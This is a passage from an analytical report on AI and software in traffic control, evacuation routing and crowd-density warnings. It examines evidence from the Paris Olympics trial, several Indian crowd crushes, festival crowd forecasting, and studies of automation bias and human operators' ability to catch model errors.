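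These results give little reason to worry about ordinary traffic warnings to people who choose their own routes, but more reason to worry about software that chooses routes for thousands of people in the same way. The game had only two identical roads, and every agent was instructed to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the avoidance.

Language-model agents can also correct themselves over time. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), all 40 simulated commuters chose the same route on the first day, but some then switched, and the split between routes became stable within 20 days. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel with language-model agents, lists simpler failures of coordination and planning. Some agents duplicated one another's pick-ups. Another agent decided to avoid a road because of past congestion, although live data showed it was clear, and then picked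 a new route that still used that road.

### Systems that work against one another

Different organisations usually manage traffic signals, navigation apps, public transport and event staff, and a sensible decision by one can disrupt another's plan. Suppose 2,400 people are leaving a stadium, and stewards hold them back for 20 minutes to prevent overcrowding on the path to the station. The railway has scheduled four extra trains in those 20 minutes, each with room for 600 people, and they leave almost empty. If the ordinary trains then have 200 free places every 10 minutes, clearing the crowd takes two hours.

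Signals and navigation apps can also reinforce each other. A signal controller gives more green time to a side route because a queue has formed there. The app registers the shorter trip and sends more drivers, so the queue grows and the controller adds more green time. This takes green time from the main road, which makes the side route look even faster by comparison.

Each of these organisations lacks information about what the others are about to do, so better software at any one of them would not solve the problem. A phone call would have been enough for the stewards and the railway, but computer systems have to be connected before an emergency. At the San Francisco hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" alerts, and Waymo's representative could not commit to doing so.

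### Navigation apps in an evacuation

In an evacuation, an empty road may be the fastest way out, or it may be empty because fire is close. An app that ranks routes by speed alone does not account for this and could send drivers towards the fire. If 30 vehicles a minute follow its advice and it receives notice of a closure five minutes late, 150 vehicles enter the road after it closes and have to turn around while others are still arriving.

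A shortcut may also add no capacity. If every road out of a valley joins a highway lane that carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, a back street that rejoins the queue just before the highway lets some drivers move ahead of others. But the last vehicle leaves no earlier, and the extra merging may delay it.

Officials can avoid some of this by assigning each neighbourhood its own route and departure time. This applies staggered advice to a case where drivers cannot learn from repeated trips. The apps then need to show the assigned route even when another looks faster. If only some apps do, drivers using the others may fill the road that officials were keeping clear for the next neighbourhood or for fire engines.

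## Whether crowd warnings work at dangerous densities

To protect a crowd, a warning system must first measure crowd density with a camera or counter, and software must raise an alarm, sometimes based on a forecast. Someone must then decide what to do, stewards must do it, and the crowd must respond as intended. A failure at any step can make the others useless. Publicly documented systems mostly use camera analytics and numerical forecasts rather than generative models. A language model that briefed a control room would depend on the same measurements, so errors in them would also affect its briefings.

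### Why counts stall in a packed crowd

Counting software usually detects heads and shoulders, and in a tight crowd the people in front hide those behind. Mint reports that outlines start to blur at about 4 to 5 people per square metre, which is roughly the density at which crushes become a danger. Umbrellas and ponchos cover heads, wet pavement reflects lamps, and poor light makes a dark coat hard to tell from the background.

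The undercount tends to grow with density, which is worse for a warning system than a constant error. The invented shares in this table illustrate the effect.

| Actual people per square metre | Share the software counts | Measured density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 80% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 68% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 50% | 4.0 |

An alarm set at 5 would never sound here. A reading of 4.0 could come from a crowd that is close to danger or from one in which people can no longer breathe.

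The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), the official assessment of video software used around the Paris Olympics, found that the software sometimes struggled to count people who stood too close together. This happened particularly in tests by the Paris police, whose cameras were mounted high up. The software also performed poorly with cameras very close to the public, because they did not capture whole bodies.

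Staff had set up the system in fine weather. Heavy rain at the start of the Games impaired some of its functions, and operators temporarily switched off certain cameras. Detection was much weaker at night, even with infrared, and better in enclosed places such as metro corridors. A slow mobile connection could also deliver too few images per second, and a camera that someone had knocked could monitor the wrong area.

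A city can partly correct for this. Staff can count people by hand in still images from each camera, at several densities and in rain, compare those counts with the software's readings, and set the alarm threshold to allow for the difference. In the table, an alarm set at a measured 3.5 would sound just before the real density reached 4. The city can also set the software to request a steward when an image is unreadable, instead of reporting a low count.

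### How early an alarm has to sound

Even a perfect count can come too late. If density rises by $g$ people per square metre each minute, and the response takes $T$ minutes to have an effect, the alarm has to sound at:

$$\rho_{\text{alarm}}=\rho_{\text{limit}}-g\,T$$

Suppose the limit is 5 people per square metre and density rises by 0.5 a minute. An operator takes one minute to check the picture, stewards take two to close the gate, and people already in the lane keep arriving for another two. To allow for those five minutes, the alarm has to sound at 2.5 people per square metre. Many crowds of that density are safe, so staff would get a lot of unnecessary alarms, which would make it tempting to raise the threshold.

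French operators often raised the alert threshold to reduce the number of alerts, setting the software to report only groups of more than ten people at over 5 per square metre. In this example, density would reach 7.5 people per square metre before the response to such an alert took effect.

If density rises by one person per square metre each minute, the formula gives an alarm level of zero. Measuring current density then cannot give enough warning, so safety depends on an entry limit set beforehand or on a forecast.

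### The French trial around the 2024 Olympics

France has published the most detailed official evaluation of crowd alerts in this group. A law of 19 May 2023 allowed software to analyse images from security cameras and drones in real time until 31 March 2025, but only to protect sports, recreational and cultural events whose size or circumstances called for it. The software could not identify individuals or learn from what it recorded. The users were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. The law also created the evaluation committee.

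Its verdict varied a great deal between functions.

| Function | Committee's view of technical performance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a closed area | Satisfactory | RATP: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Satisfactory | Paris police: 21 alerts, none false |
| Crowd density | Satisfactory, with reservations | RATP: 305 correct alerts, 41 false |
| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain | SNCF: two detections, too few to judge |
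| Abandoned objects | Uneven | RATP: 42 correct alerts, 151 false |
| Firearms | Uneven | Cannes: early false alarms from outstretched arms |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory | Confusion with car lights and illuminated signs |
| Person on the ground | Very unsatisfactory | Cannes: confusion with the pavement |

The Paris police recorded 401 crowd-density alerts during the Paralympics, of which 42 were false. About nine in ten were correct, and the share was nearly the same in RATP's figures. This is a good result for software that analyses crowds outdoors and in busy stations.

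The share of alerts that were correct covers only the alerts the software raised, not the dense crowds it missed. If the software missed 400 dense crowds while correctly reporting 359, nine in ten of its alerts would still be correct. To count the missed crowds, people would have had to watch the same video and compare what they saw with the software's alerts. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for such checks on a sample, and for staged incidents, but operators made few of these checks.

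In one check, made after crowding at the Gare de Lyon station on 30 July 2024, SNCF found that none of the cameras set up for density alerts could have detected the crowding. Better counting software would not have helped, because the problem was where the cameras pointed and what was happening in front of them.

The density alerts also had little practical effect. RATP judged only one of its 305 correct alerts useful to its operations. The Paris police counted 55 useful alerts that led the command room to act, but that total covers four functions. The committee does not say how many concerned density, but it concluded that no case of high density had required an intervention on the ground.

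The committee believes that staff would have reacted to a truly abnormal density without the software, since such crowds form at busy places where staff already stand. This is plausible for an Olympics with exceptional numbers of police, but less so for a street festival with a handful of volunteers. A steward inside a crowd often cannot see how dense it is 30 metres ahead. The trial did not test whether staff would react without the software, because no crowd at these sites became dangerous enough to need rescuing.

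Users liked the system more than its results might suggest. RATP's staff were enthusiastic, and five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue. A Paris officer was less enthusiastic, telling the committee that the system was perhaps the future but not the present. Operators got better at using the software over time, mainly through better camera settings and closer work with the supplier. In Cannes, agents who had found the first test discouraging were much more positive after the later ones.

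Politicians drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Thomas Dumortier, a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, stresses that neither members of parliament nor the committee found that the software had contributed significantly to the Games' security (Dumortier (2026)). The Sénat, the upper house, considered the results too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the system and saw several reasons to prolong the trial. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games discusses using the trial there. Prolonging it makes sense only if the operators also measure how many crowds the software misses this time, since more alerts of the same kind would not show whether the warnings work at dangerous densities.

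### A 99 per cent claim in Bengaluru

Suppliers often publish a single accuracy figure. After 11 people died in a crush outside Bengaluru's M. Chinnaswamy Stadium in 2025, the cricket team Royal Challengers Bengaluru bought JARVIS, a system from the Indian company Staqu. It analyses video from more than 500 cameras already at the stadium. Business Today reports that Staqu claims 99 per cent "detection accuracy", but the figure is for earlier events, including the G20 summit and the opening of the Ram temple in Ayodhya.

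It is unclear from Staqu's claim what the system detected. JARVIS also recognises faces, reads number plates and flags people in restricted areas, and a good score at any of these would not be evidence that it can count a packed crowd. Staqu's figure also can't be compared with the French results, because the French nine in ten is a share of alerts, while Staqu's might be a share of faces, vehicles or video frames.

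The company's founder, Atul Rai, says the software flags a potential emergency only when an unexpected rise in density coincides with people running in the same zone. This should prevent false alarms when fans jump up after a win. In a crush, however, people are packed too tightly to run, so a slow build-up at a gate might never trigger this alert. Rai says the system separately tracks crowd build-up and alerts staff before density reaches a critical level. This second alert is the important one for preventing a crush, but it depends on accurate counts in dense crowds, where counting is hardest.

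Camera positions also matter. Rai describes monitoring as starting when people enter the stadium gates, but the 2025 crush happened outside them. The club could publish the areas its cameras cover and the share of dense scenes in which the software's count was close to a manual count.

### Forecasts for a festival held every five years

A forecast can give the minutes of warning that an alarm does not, but rare events leave little past data to base one on. Amsterdam's SAIL, a five-day maritime festival, normally takes place every five years. *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2020 edition was cancelled because of the pandemic and that about 2.5 million people came in 2025.

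*Short-term crowd forecasting for SAIL2025* (Daamen, Hari and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-generative model that learned only from live sensor, weather and event data during the festival. Its first part is LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the others. The system retrained this part periodically as new data arrived. The second part is a Kalman filter, which adjusts the forecast to the latest measurement. If the current forecast is 100 people and the sensor counts 120, a filter that gives both equal weight moves the estimate to 110.

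The third part turns each forecast, up to four hours ahead, into a range that should contain the actual count 90 per cent of the time. The method, conformalized quantile regression, first has the model predict a lower bound $\ell_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$. It then measures how far each actual count $y_i$ in a separate set of data fell outside them:

$$E_i=\max\left(\ell_i-y_i,\;y_i-u_i\right)$$

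The error $E_i$ is negative if the count was inside the range. The software finds a value that about 90 per cent of these errors do not exceed, and moves both bounds outwards by that amount. If the model predicts 80 to 120 people and the value is 15, the operator gets a range of 65 to 135. In *Probabilistic time-series crowd forecasting at Hague Beach, the Netherlands* (Hari, Daamen and colleagues, 2026), ranges made this way contained the actual count about as often as they should. But the method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

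A forecast range is more useful to an operator than a single number. Suppose an entrance can handle 160 people a minute and the forecast is 140. If the range is 130 to 150, staff don't need to intervene. If it is 100 to 190, they have good reason to open a holding area and send extra stewards. A range that is always very wide would contain the actual flow but wouldn't help staff decide what to do, so a fair test has to report how wide the ranges are as well as how often they contain the actual flow.

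In their abstract, Daamen and colleagues call the four-hour forecasts robust but give no measured error. Tests of other models on the same festival's data show that the task was hard. In *How Good Are Time-Series Foundation Models for Pedestrian Crowd Count Forecasting?*, Hari, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods, including a plain LightGBM model without the filter, the weather or the event programme. At a busy sensor that counted an average of 103 people every three minutes, the best forecast for the following 24 hours was off by an average of 89.3 people. That forecast simply repeated the previous day's counts, and every trained or pretrained model had an average error at least 20 people higher.

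Those figures are for the last day, when the trained models had learned from all four earlier days. The pretrained models used at most the previous 24 hours of data. Learned models did better over shorter periods and at quieter places. In three of the four daily tests, LightGBM gave the most accurate two-hour forecasts for the busy sensor. When the trained models had only one day of festival data, the best two-hour forecasts came from Chronos-2, which Amazon had pretrained on many other kinds of data.

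On the evening of 23 August, fireworks brought the crowd back between 20:00 and 21:20. None of the seven methods predicted this surge from the counts. The software had no information about the fireworks, although the organisers had the programme. Hari and colleagues' result does not show that the model by Daamen and colleagues missed the surge, because that model did receive event data. But it does show that a schedule can be more useful than a better algorithm. *Evaluating Crowd Flow Forecasting Algorithms for Indoor Pedestrian Spaces*, a benchmark built on simulated crowds, supports this, as it found that all its data-driven models did poorly in scenarios they had not encountered before.

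Li and colleagues tested forecasts that give a range instead of a single number. They used two pretrained models to forecast counts for the next hour in 40 steps of 90 seconds, with each range meant to contain the actual count 80 per cent of the time. For the best version of Chronos-2, the range for the first step contained the actual count in 77 to 83 per cent of daytime forecasts, depending on the sensor. The ranges for all 40 steps contained it in 39 to 69 per cent of daytime forecasts. On most sensors, the first miss came after an average of about 40 to 45 minutes.

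If misses fell at random, an 80 per cent range would contain the count for 40 steps in a row only about once in 7,500 forecasts. The misses must therefore come in clusters, separated by long accurate stretches. The range is dependable most of the time, but once a count falls outside it, the next few probably will too. Staff should treat a first miss as a sign that something unusual is happening and go and look.

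All these forecasts are also limited because the SAIL sensors count people who walk past, and flow alone does not determine density. In the earlier example of a 3-metre lane, 4.8 people a second passed at a density of 4 people per square metre. The same number would pass at 1.6 per square metre if everyone walked at 1 metre per second. A falling count can mean that the crowd is thinning or jamming up, so a crush warning also needs walking speeds or a direct measure of density.

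### What happened in Kolkata

Outside a planned festival zone, the last steps of the chain can matter most. On 17 October 2026, a crush at the Chorbagan pandal, a temporary structure for the Durga Puja festival in north Kolkata, killed 19 people and injured 25. It began at about 7:40 p.m. in heavy rain, according to NDTV Profit's *Announcement Before Deadly Kolkata Stampede Caught On Video*. According to preliminary accounts in The Indian Express, people outside moved towards the pandal as the rain began, some fell, and the crowd behind kept pressing forward.

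Videos appear to capture a loudspeaker message telling people inside to leave and those outside to stay away because the pandal was collapsing. People inside hesitated to step into the rain while others were still trying to get in. Police told reporters that the gates and the approach road were narrow, and that some visitors tried to escape through the entrance (Sharma, in *Rain, narrow exits, false alert*). A senior officer said that the organisers had no clear plan and had arranged everything verbally, and that there were too few police and private guards.

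Kumari's *Kolkata stampede probe hits blind spot* reports that investigators now regard the announcement as the crucial factor and describe the collapse warning as false. I would treat that conclusion as tentative. The state's chief minister also mentioned whistles blown by security guards, and Mint's *‘Pandal will collapse’* notes that the newspaper could not verify the video. The police are also investigating an evening when residents say most officers stood near the VIP entrance instead of where the crowd was.

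According to Mint, the Kolkata Police command centre receives video from thousands of cameras across the city, and algorithms raise an alert when local crowd density passes a safety threshold. None of these accounts mentions whether the system raised an alert for Chorbagan or had a usable view of the lane.

The pandal had its own cameras, but investigators found that 17 of the 30 did not work, including two of the three at the exit. It is unclear whether any of the 30 fed the police system. At least four explanations are possible: no camera covered the crowd, the software undercounted it, an alert went out and nobody acted, or staff acted too late. Each calls for a different remedy, and the deaths alone are not enough to determine which one occurred.

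An early alert might have helped if someone had used it to stop entry before the rain, or to open a covered waiting area. Once people had begun to push in from the street, the message to the crowd mattered more than the alert. Suppose 800 people are inside and the exit lets out 160 a minute. Clearing the pandal takes five minutes even if everyone walks calmly, and telling all 800 to leave at once only adds pressure at the door. Stewards would have to stop entry, clear the space outside the exit, and then release visitors in groups.

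Loudspeakers are still necessary. An inquiry into the 2005 crush at Mandhardevi in western India, which killed 293 people, listed the lack of a public-address system among the causes. But the Kolkata announcement is a reason not to let generative models address crowds directly, because broadcasting a false report of a collapse would have the same effect whether it came from software or a frightened person.

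On 21 October the state set up an investigation team with three months to report. Its remit includes overcrowding, weather, gate management, rumours, electrical failure, and entry and exit arrangements (Chowdhuri (2026), in *Bengal Forms SIT to Probe Chorbagan Stampede, Seeks Report in 3 Months*). The next day, the head of the team said three months was too short but promised to try to meet the deadline, according to Hindustan Times' *Three months too short to submit stampede probe report* (2026). The command centre's alert log for that evening would help establish whether the software's crowd warnings worked.

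### Missing analytics in Puri

An official inquiry into another Indian crush shows why such records matter. Three people died and at least 20 were injured near the Gundicha temple in Puri on 29 June 2025. The crush happened when two trucks carrying wood entered a space where about 1,500 worshippers had gathered at 4 a.m. The city had promoted an AI-based control centre that was supposed to monitor the festival.

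According to *Top cops were absent, AI surveillance failed*, a Hindustan Times article based on excerpts of the unpublished inquiry report, only 123 of the 275 planned cameras worked at any point, and the software for measuring crowd density was missing. Although the inquiry's main finding was that the AI had failed, it therefore offers no evidence about how well a density model works in a dangerous crowd.

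The inquiry also found that officers near the chariots failed to tell their superiors about the growing crowd and the delayed rituals, and that they let a truck through. The officer in charge of the control centre raised no alarm despite evident crowd pressure (The New Indian Express' *Rath Yatra stampede*). Two senior officers responsible for the area were absent. The inquiry recommended action against seven officers and a ban on the supplier.

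Working density software might have added one more warning, but the control room was already failing to act on what staff could see. In Puri, at the Gare de Lyon and perhaps in Kolkata, the documented problems were with cameras and people more than with algorithms. A city that bought a better model without fixing those problems would gain very little.

### Evidence that warnings prevent harm

Counting deaths is a poor way to test a warning system, because crushes are rare. Suppose one event day in 2,000 ends in a crush. Even without warnings, 100 event days in a row would pass safely about 95 per cent of the time. A system that halved the risk would have to run for 4,000 days, on average, to prevent one crush. Evaluators can therefore learn almost nothing about the model from a supplier's record of safe events, and little from one disaster.

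Time spent at a dangerous density is a better measure because it occurs far more often. An organiser could send alerts to staff on a randomly chosen half of a festival's evenings. On the other evenings the system would only record the alerts, unless density reached a higher limit at which staff are always alerted. If density in the busiest lane exceeds 4 people per square metre for 30 minutes an evening without alerts and 12 minutes with them, the alerts are probably helping. People would have to measure those minutes by hand from recorded video, because the software's own counts would leave out the crowds it missed.

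The comparison should include the surrounding streets, because closing a gate can lower density in the lane but create a worse crowd at the corner before it, just as traffic advice can move a jam. The comparison should also record false alarms, since staff who close gates in response to one will hesitate the next time.

Each step also needs its own test. Comparing the software's results with hand counts at different densities, in rain and after dark, would show what share of dense crowds it detects. Time stamps would show how long it takes to get from the first dangerous reading to an alert, a decision and a closed gate. Members of the Comité d'évaluation heard that RATP had halved its response time after an alert. This is the right kind of result, but the committee does not report the actual times or link the improvement to crowd density.

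The crowd's response is the hardest part to test, because nobody can safely pack volunteers to 6 people per square metre to try out an announcement. Organisers can test messages at low densities and check whether people understand which way to go. For higher densities, they have to learn from video of real events, including the many where a crowd became dangerously dense and then dispersed without injury.

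## Whether human operators can catch a model's errors

Nearly every deployment described so far comes with an assurance that a person remains in charge. Caltrans staff review each answer, experts at a Chinese traffic authority approve each timing plan, and French operators decided how to respond to each crowd alert. The protection this gives depends on whether the person steps in before, while or after the model's output takes effect.

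### Approval, supervision and later review

If an operator must approve every action, each check has to be finished before the next decision is due. An operator who needs two minutes per proposal can handle 30 an hour, which is enough for slower decisions, such as tomorrow's timing plan or a diversion route, but not for a new signal phase every 30 seconds. The operator also needs information that did not come from the model, such as a camera image or a call to a steward, and must be free to reject the proposal.

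Under supervision, the system acts by itself and the operator can override it. In the earlier example of a road that filled after three signal cycles, the operator would have four and a half minutes to step in if each cycle lasted 90 seconds. An operator watching 40 intersections for 15 seconds each returns to the same one only every ten minutes. Supervision on that scale works only with an alarm that the traffic itself triggers. The operator also needs authority to switch to a fixed plan or close a gate without asking a superior.

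Reviewing a model's decisions afterwards can stop it from repeating a mistake, though it can't prevent the first one. Reviewers need a record of what the model received, what it answered and what then happened on the street, and they need the authority to suspend the model. If they check 100 random decisions a day and one decision in 100 is faulty, the first day's sample has a 63 per cent chance of including a faulty one. If one in 1,000 is faulty, the chance is about 10 per cent on the first day and 50 per cent after a week. Random samples will also contain few emergencies, so staff should review every serious incident separately.

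### Nine safety drafts per engineer in two weeks

Staff have plenty of time to check the output of Road Safety Insights, the companion to Caltrans's traffic tool. It combines more than 30 datasets and uses AI models to examine street-view and satellite images. It then drafts a "safety investigation digest" on a location that may be dangerous for pedestrians or cyclists, with suggested improvements and the standards behind them. According to ITS America (2025), the consulting firm Deloitte used Google's Gemini models in the original trial.

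The tool launched on 1 November 2025. In the first two weeks, nearly 60 engineers entered 1,161 prompts and generated 560 drafts, an average of about nine per engineer. The California Department of Technology says one digest used to take 20 to 30 hours to compile, and so estimates that the tool saved 11,200 to 16,800 hours of work.

That estimate is misleading. Compiling 560 digests by hand in a fortnight would have taken each of the 60 engineers at least 187 hours. If each had worked 80 hours on nothing else, they could have produced 160 to 240 in total, so most of the digests would never have been compiled by hand. The extra drafts may still be valuable, because engineers can now look at many more locations, but each one adds to the checking.

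To check a draft properly, an engineer has to confirm that the crashes happened at this location and not at the next junction, look for crashes the draft left out, and verify that the images show the road as it is now. The suggested improvement must also fit both the site and the cited standard. If this takes four hours per draft, nine drafts take 36 hours, or nearly half of two working weeks. At 30 minutes each, they take less than five hours, but the engineer could easily overlook a missing crash. A reviewer also starts from a finished text, without the knowledge of the records that engineers gained by compiling a digest by hand.

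Neither the department nor the State of California's *Vulnerable roadway users safety project* page gives an error rate for the drafts. The 95 per cent accuracy figure is for the traffic tool. The department says that staff review every output, but it does not say how long they take or how many drafts they correct or reject.

Caltrans could check the drafts by having engineers compile 20 randomly chosen digests by hand and comparing the two versions. This would take 400 to 600 hours, less than 4 per cent of the claimed saving. Even if all 20 drafts were free of serious errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, so a larger sample would be better. Caltrans could also test the reviewers directly by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many they find.

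### A false alarm every two and a half minutes

Control rooms have much less time. Suppose software judges the images from 400 cameras once a minute for 12 hours, making 288,000 judgements. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 288 false alarms a day, or one every two and a half minutes. If there were two real emergencies and the software caught both, there would be 144 false alarms for every real one. At one minute each, the false alarms would take up almost five hours of an operator's day.

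If errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row from the same camera would cut false alarms to about one every three and a half days. But a wet lens can cause the same error minute after minute, so the real improvement would be smaller. Every genuine alarm would also come a minute later. Caltrans research on automatic incident detection describes the same trade-off, in which fewer false alarms generally mean slower detection.

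Radar detects stopped vehicles on stretches of England's motorways where the hard shoulder has become a traffic lane. The specification allows no more than 15 per cent of alerts to be false, but Huseyin (2022), in *Safety targets being missed on smart motorways, ORR finds*, reported that between 63.8 and 83.5 per cent were false, depending on the region. False alerts also triggered messages on roadside signs automatically, so drivers saw the warnings before any operator had checked them.

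Engineers then changed the software, partly to filter out repeated alerts from vehicles stopped in ordinary queues. In the first tests at three sites, 1 to 10 per cent of alerts were false and the system detected 91 to 97 per cent of stopped vehicles, according to the regulator, ORR. The changes had apparently removed most of the false alarms without reducing detection. The systems still need regular retesting, though. Ames (2025), in *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests*, reported that a third of those tested in 2024 missed the minimum detection rate, although the tests covered only 12 locations.

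Cutting the number of alarms may not be enough to make people act on them. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen's emergency control room. Software analysed live calls and flagged 5,242 eligible ones as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers got an alert on their main screen for a random half of these, and the software recorded the rest without displaying an alert.

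The analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of them with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were also no faster with the alert. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. In 22 cases, dispatchers failed to recognise an arrest even though the alert was on the screen.

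The control room displayed only about five of these alerts a day, so their volume does not explain the result. About 82 per cent were false, and the software gave no reasons for them, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes. Dispatchers therefore had some cause to trust their own judgement. But heeding every alert would have increased urgent ambulance dispatches by only 2.7 per cent, so acting on many of the false alarms would have been worthwhile.

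In a simulated traffic control room at Georgia Tech, operators did better with a system that raised many false alarms but caught more incidents and caught them quickly (*Incident detection system design*). A city should therefore set its alarm threshold by comparing the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed emergency. Sending a steward to check a false alarm takes little effort, but closing the only exit because of one could itself be dangerous.

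### When people follow wrong advice

Operators can also trust a system too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of this bias.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

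The closest traffic experiment, Morar's *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (2018), gave a milder result. Students decided whether to raise, lower or keep the rate at which a ramp signal released cars. A computer made suggestions that were right 25 per cent of the time in one condition and 81 per cent in the other. The nineteen students who completed every part made 128 decisions each and got no feedback on their answers. On average, they were right 90 per cent of the time with the less accurate suggestions and 94 per cent with the more accurate ones.

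Morar and Baber (2017) write in the published summary of *Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* that participants tended to accept the better aid's suggestions even when these were wrong. I think the numbers support a weaker claim. The typical student agreed with that aid 81 per cent of the time, the same rate as a student who ignored it and always answered correctly. Only 6 per cent of answers were wrong, compared with 19 per cent of suggestions, so at most about a third of the wrong suggestions can have led to a wrong answer. That would still be too many for a crowd emergency, but it is far less severe than the collapse among the radiologists.

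The difference may arise because students could check each suggestion against a graph using a simple rule, whereas judging a mammogram takes years of training.

An earlier experiment by Morar shows that people can miss a mismatch in location even in an easy task. Participants had to reject a suggestion if the panels on the screen referred to different ramps. Three experts from a traffic control room in Grenoble got 97 to 100 per cent of all trials right. Thirteen of the 16 students did worse, and when the suggestion fitted the graph but the panels referred to different ramps, those 13 typically got only one trial in eight right. Eye tracking of seven students suggested that the weaker ones looked at the graph for much longer than at the two panels used only to check whether the ramps matched. This kind of mistake would let an operator approve a crash response that is sensible but applies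 to the wrong road.

Other evidence also suggests that effort and expertise affect whether people catch a model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

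None of this settles how control room staff would respond to a language model. Its fluent, confident text might make people trust it more, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

### Reasons that may not explain the choice

The reason a language model gives for a decision can sound convincing without describing what led to that decision, because the model writes the reason in the same way as the rest of its answer, by producing likely text. Supporters of language models often point out that they give a reason for each decision, which a queue-based controller does not.

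LLMLight learned to imitate GPT-4's explanations of another controller's choices. Those explanations could be sound traffic engineering yet unrelated to how the controller had made its choices. Traffic-R1's first training stage included no separate reward for an accurate explanation.

Even an honest explanation may not help people catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. In some trials of Morar's main experiment, students saw the computer's reason and also had to select their own. Decisions then took 9.5 seconds instead of 6, and when the better aid answered first, median accuracy fell from 100 to 94 per cent. The design can't separate the effect of reading a reason from that of having to give one, but the extra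 step did not make students more careful.

An operator can still treat a model's stated reason as a list of claims to check. If the model recommends holding northbound traffic because a lorry is blocking Mill Street, the operator can check a camera to see whether it is. A reason such as "overall network conditions favour this option" gives the operator nothing specific to check. Software can help by displaying the relevant police report or camera image next to the claim. It should take the report or image directly from the original system, because a language model could also invent a quotation.

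### Losing practice at manual control

Operators get less practice at working without a system the more often it works. *Road Network Operations*, a guide from the World Road Association (PIARC), calls it an irony of automation that people end up monitoring machines, a job they are badly suited to.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, studied part of this question with six experienced London rail signallers in a training simulator. Each signaller worked three 30-minute sessions, one setting every route by hand, one using preset routes, and one using software that set routes from the timetable. Halfway through each session, a platform at a busy station closed.

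The automatic system had the best average score for keeping to the timetable, at 85 per cent compared with 75 per cent under manual control. Signallers using it spent about six minutes of every 15 sitting back and watching, compared with 22 seconds under manual control. When the platform closed, their workload rating on a nine-point scale rose from 1.8 to 3.7. This was the steepest rise of the three conditions, though the rating under manual control was still higher, at 5.5.

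These results favour automation, but the signallers didn't have to notice that something had gone wrong, which is the hardest part of supervision, because a researcher told them about the closure. All six had at least five years' experience in their signal box. A 90-minute experiment can't show how well they would work after several years of mostly watching, or how a new recruit would learn to route trains by hand.

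There is little evidence of lost skill in traffic control rooms. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) lists it among the risks of automated train operation, along with loss of vigilance and over-reliance, but does not measure it. Operators could still lose a worrying amount of practice. If ten operators plan 200 diversions a year, each plans 20 on average. If a model drafts 90 per cent of them, each operator plans only two, probably the most difficult. Traffic-R1's developers claim that it halves operators' workload, so a city that uses such a system could use some of the saved hours for manual practice.

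### What helps operators

People also miss emergencies when they work without software. Over the whole Copenhagen trial, dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent of cardiac arrests, while the software flagged 85 per cent. Removing a flawed model can therefore leave the public worse off, and it may be better to improve how people and software work together.

Some experimental evidence supports displays that make checking easier. In *Ecological interface design*, 16 people monitored automated advice in a simulated air traffic task. A diagram of the available solutions helped them detect and diagnose faulty advice in a complex situation. A similar display for a traffic signal might show how much room is left on each road beyond the intersection, so an operator could see at once that a proposed green light would send traffic into a full street.

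There is weaker evidence that showing operators how confident a system is helps them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that doing so did not improve people's accuracy, speed or workload when they managed uncrewed vehicles. Some earlier studies found that alarms graded by likelihood did help, perhaps because participants had a second task and less time to check. A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate, so a city would have to test whether answers marked "90 per cent" are right nine times out of ten.

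Another approach is to have operators decide before they see the model's advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Morar's thesis found that this order had no effect on accuracy, but the published summary of the same experiment reports that it affected performance. The approach suits a planner choosing a diversion route better than an operator who has only seconds to act.

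According to *Check the box!*, people in flight simulators relied less blindly on automation when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. They also did better after researchers warned them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify. Two-person crews were just as prone to automation bias as individuals, so a second signature on an approval form may achieve little unless the second person checks a different source.

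None of these experiments tested rehearsed takeovers or an operator's authority to stop people entering a site, although both seem essential for crowds. An organiser could test both in a drill that sends the control room true and false alerts at unannounced times, while observers record how long staff take to check each one and close the right gate. On one evening, the duty manager should leave the phone unanswered, to find out whether staff will stop entry on their own authority.

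## Who is responsible and what the law requires

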